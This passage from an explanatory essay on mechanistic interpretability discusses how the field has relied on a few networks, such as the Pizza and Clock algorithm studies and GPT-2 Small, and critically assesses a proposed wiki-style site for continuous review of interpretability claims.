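A whole field can end up learning about only one network. Zhong and colleagues discovered the Pizza algorithm by changing the attention in Nanda's original design. If everyone had kept that design, the Clock algorithm might have looked universal. McCracken and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly used modular addition with a prime modulus and a few representative networks. Much of the research on circuits has similarly relied on GPT-2 Small. One remedy is to start each study on the shared network, so that others can compare the results, and then test the main claim on a network that nobody has used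 for that purpose.

### A proposal for continuous review

Even after researchers resolve a dispute, a newcomer may read only the original paper. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a website where people would keep reviewing interpretability research after publication. They could post failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments, with the code and data attached, and others could continue the work.

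The site would have pages for proposed guidelines, such as "run the method on a random network". Researchers would debate each one, cite experiments for and against it, and revise it as new evidence came in, as editors do on Wikipedia. Professional auditors could use the guidelines that the evidence supported. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct.

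They also propose recording what each claim depends on, down to a particular graph or assumption. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would alert people who followed the claim. AI agents could trace these connections and suggest how likely a claim is to be true, but people would check the results. When Wu and colleagues showed that Stander's interventions also gave favourable results where the coset explanation was false, such an alert could have prompted other researchers who relied on similar interventions to recheck their work.

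The proposal appeared at a leading conference on language technology in July 2026, but Lan and colleagues have not yet tested it with users, so there is no evidence yet that the site would improve anyone's judgement of a claim. They offer sample guidelines, an imagined audit of a medical model and a simple example of an audit by a language model. They say they have no active users yet and may begin with surveys and workshops.

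Their main example also supports the proposal less than they suggest. They say inconsistent methods made the two explanations of shuffling hard to compare. The teams did analyse their networks differently, but they used the same task and architecture, and both ran ablations. Wu and colleagues resolved the disagreement by finding structure that both teams had missed. A guideline might have made the first two teams more cautious, but it probably would not have led them to the tetrahedron.

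The hardest problem is finding people to do the work, since checking other people's research brings little prestige, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They hope that public portfolios of reviews, and credit for small contributions, would attract volunteers, as reputation does on the programming site Stack Overflow. That depends on employers and universities valuing such portfolios, which they don't reliably do now. Lan and colleagues cite as one precedent a 2001 standard for reporting gene-activity experiments, which spread partly because journals required it. Their site couldn't require researchers to follow its guidelines unless conferences adopted them.

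Volunteers may write interesting critiques, but someone also has to merge duplicates, settle disputes and update old pages. AI agents could do some of this. A sensible start would be a small trial in which paid editors maintain pages on ten disputed claims for a year. Some researchers would then predict the results of new replications using the pages, while others would use only the original papers. If the pages did not improve the predictions, maintaining them would not be worth the cost.
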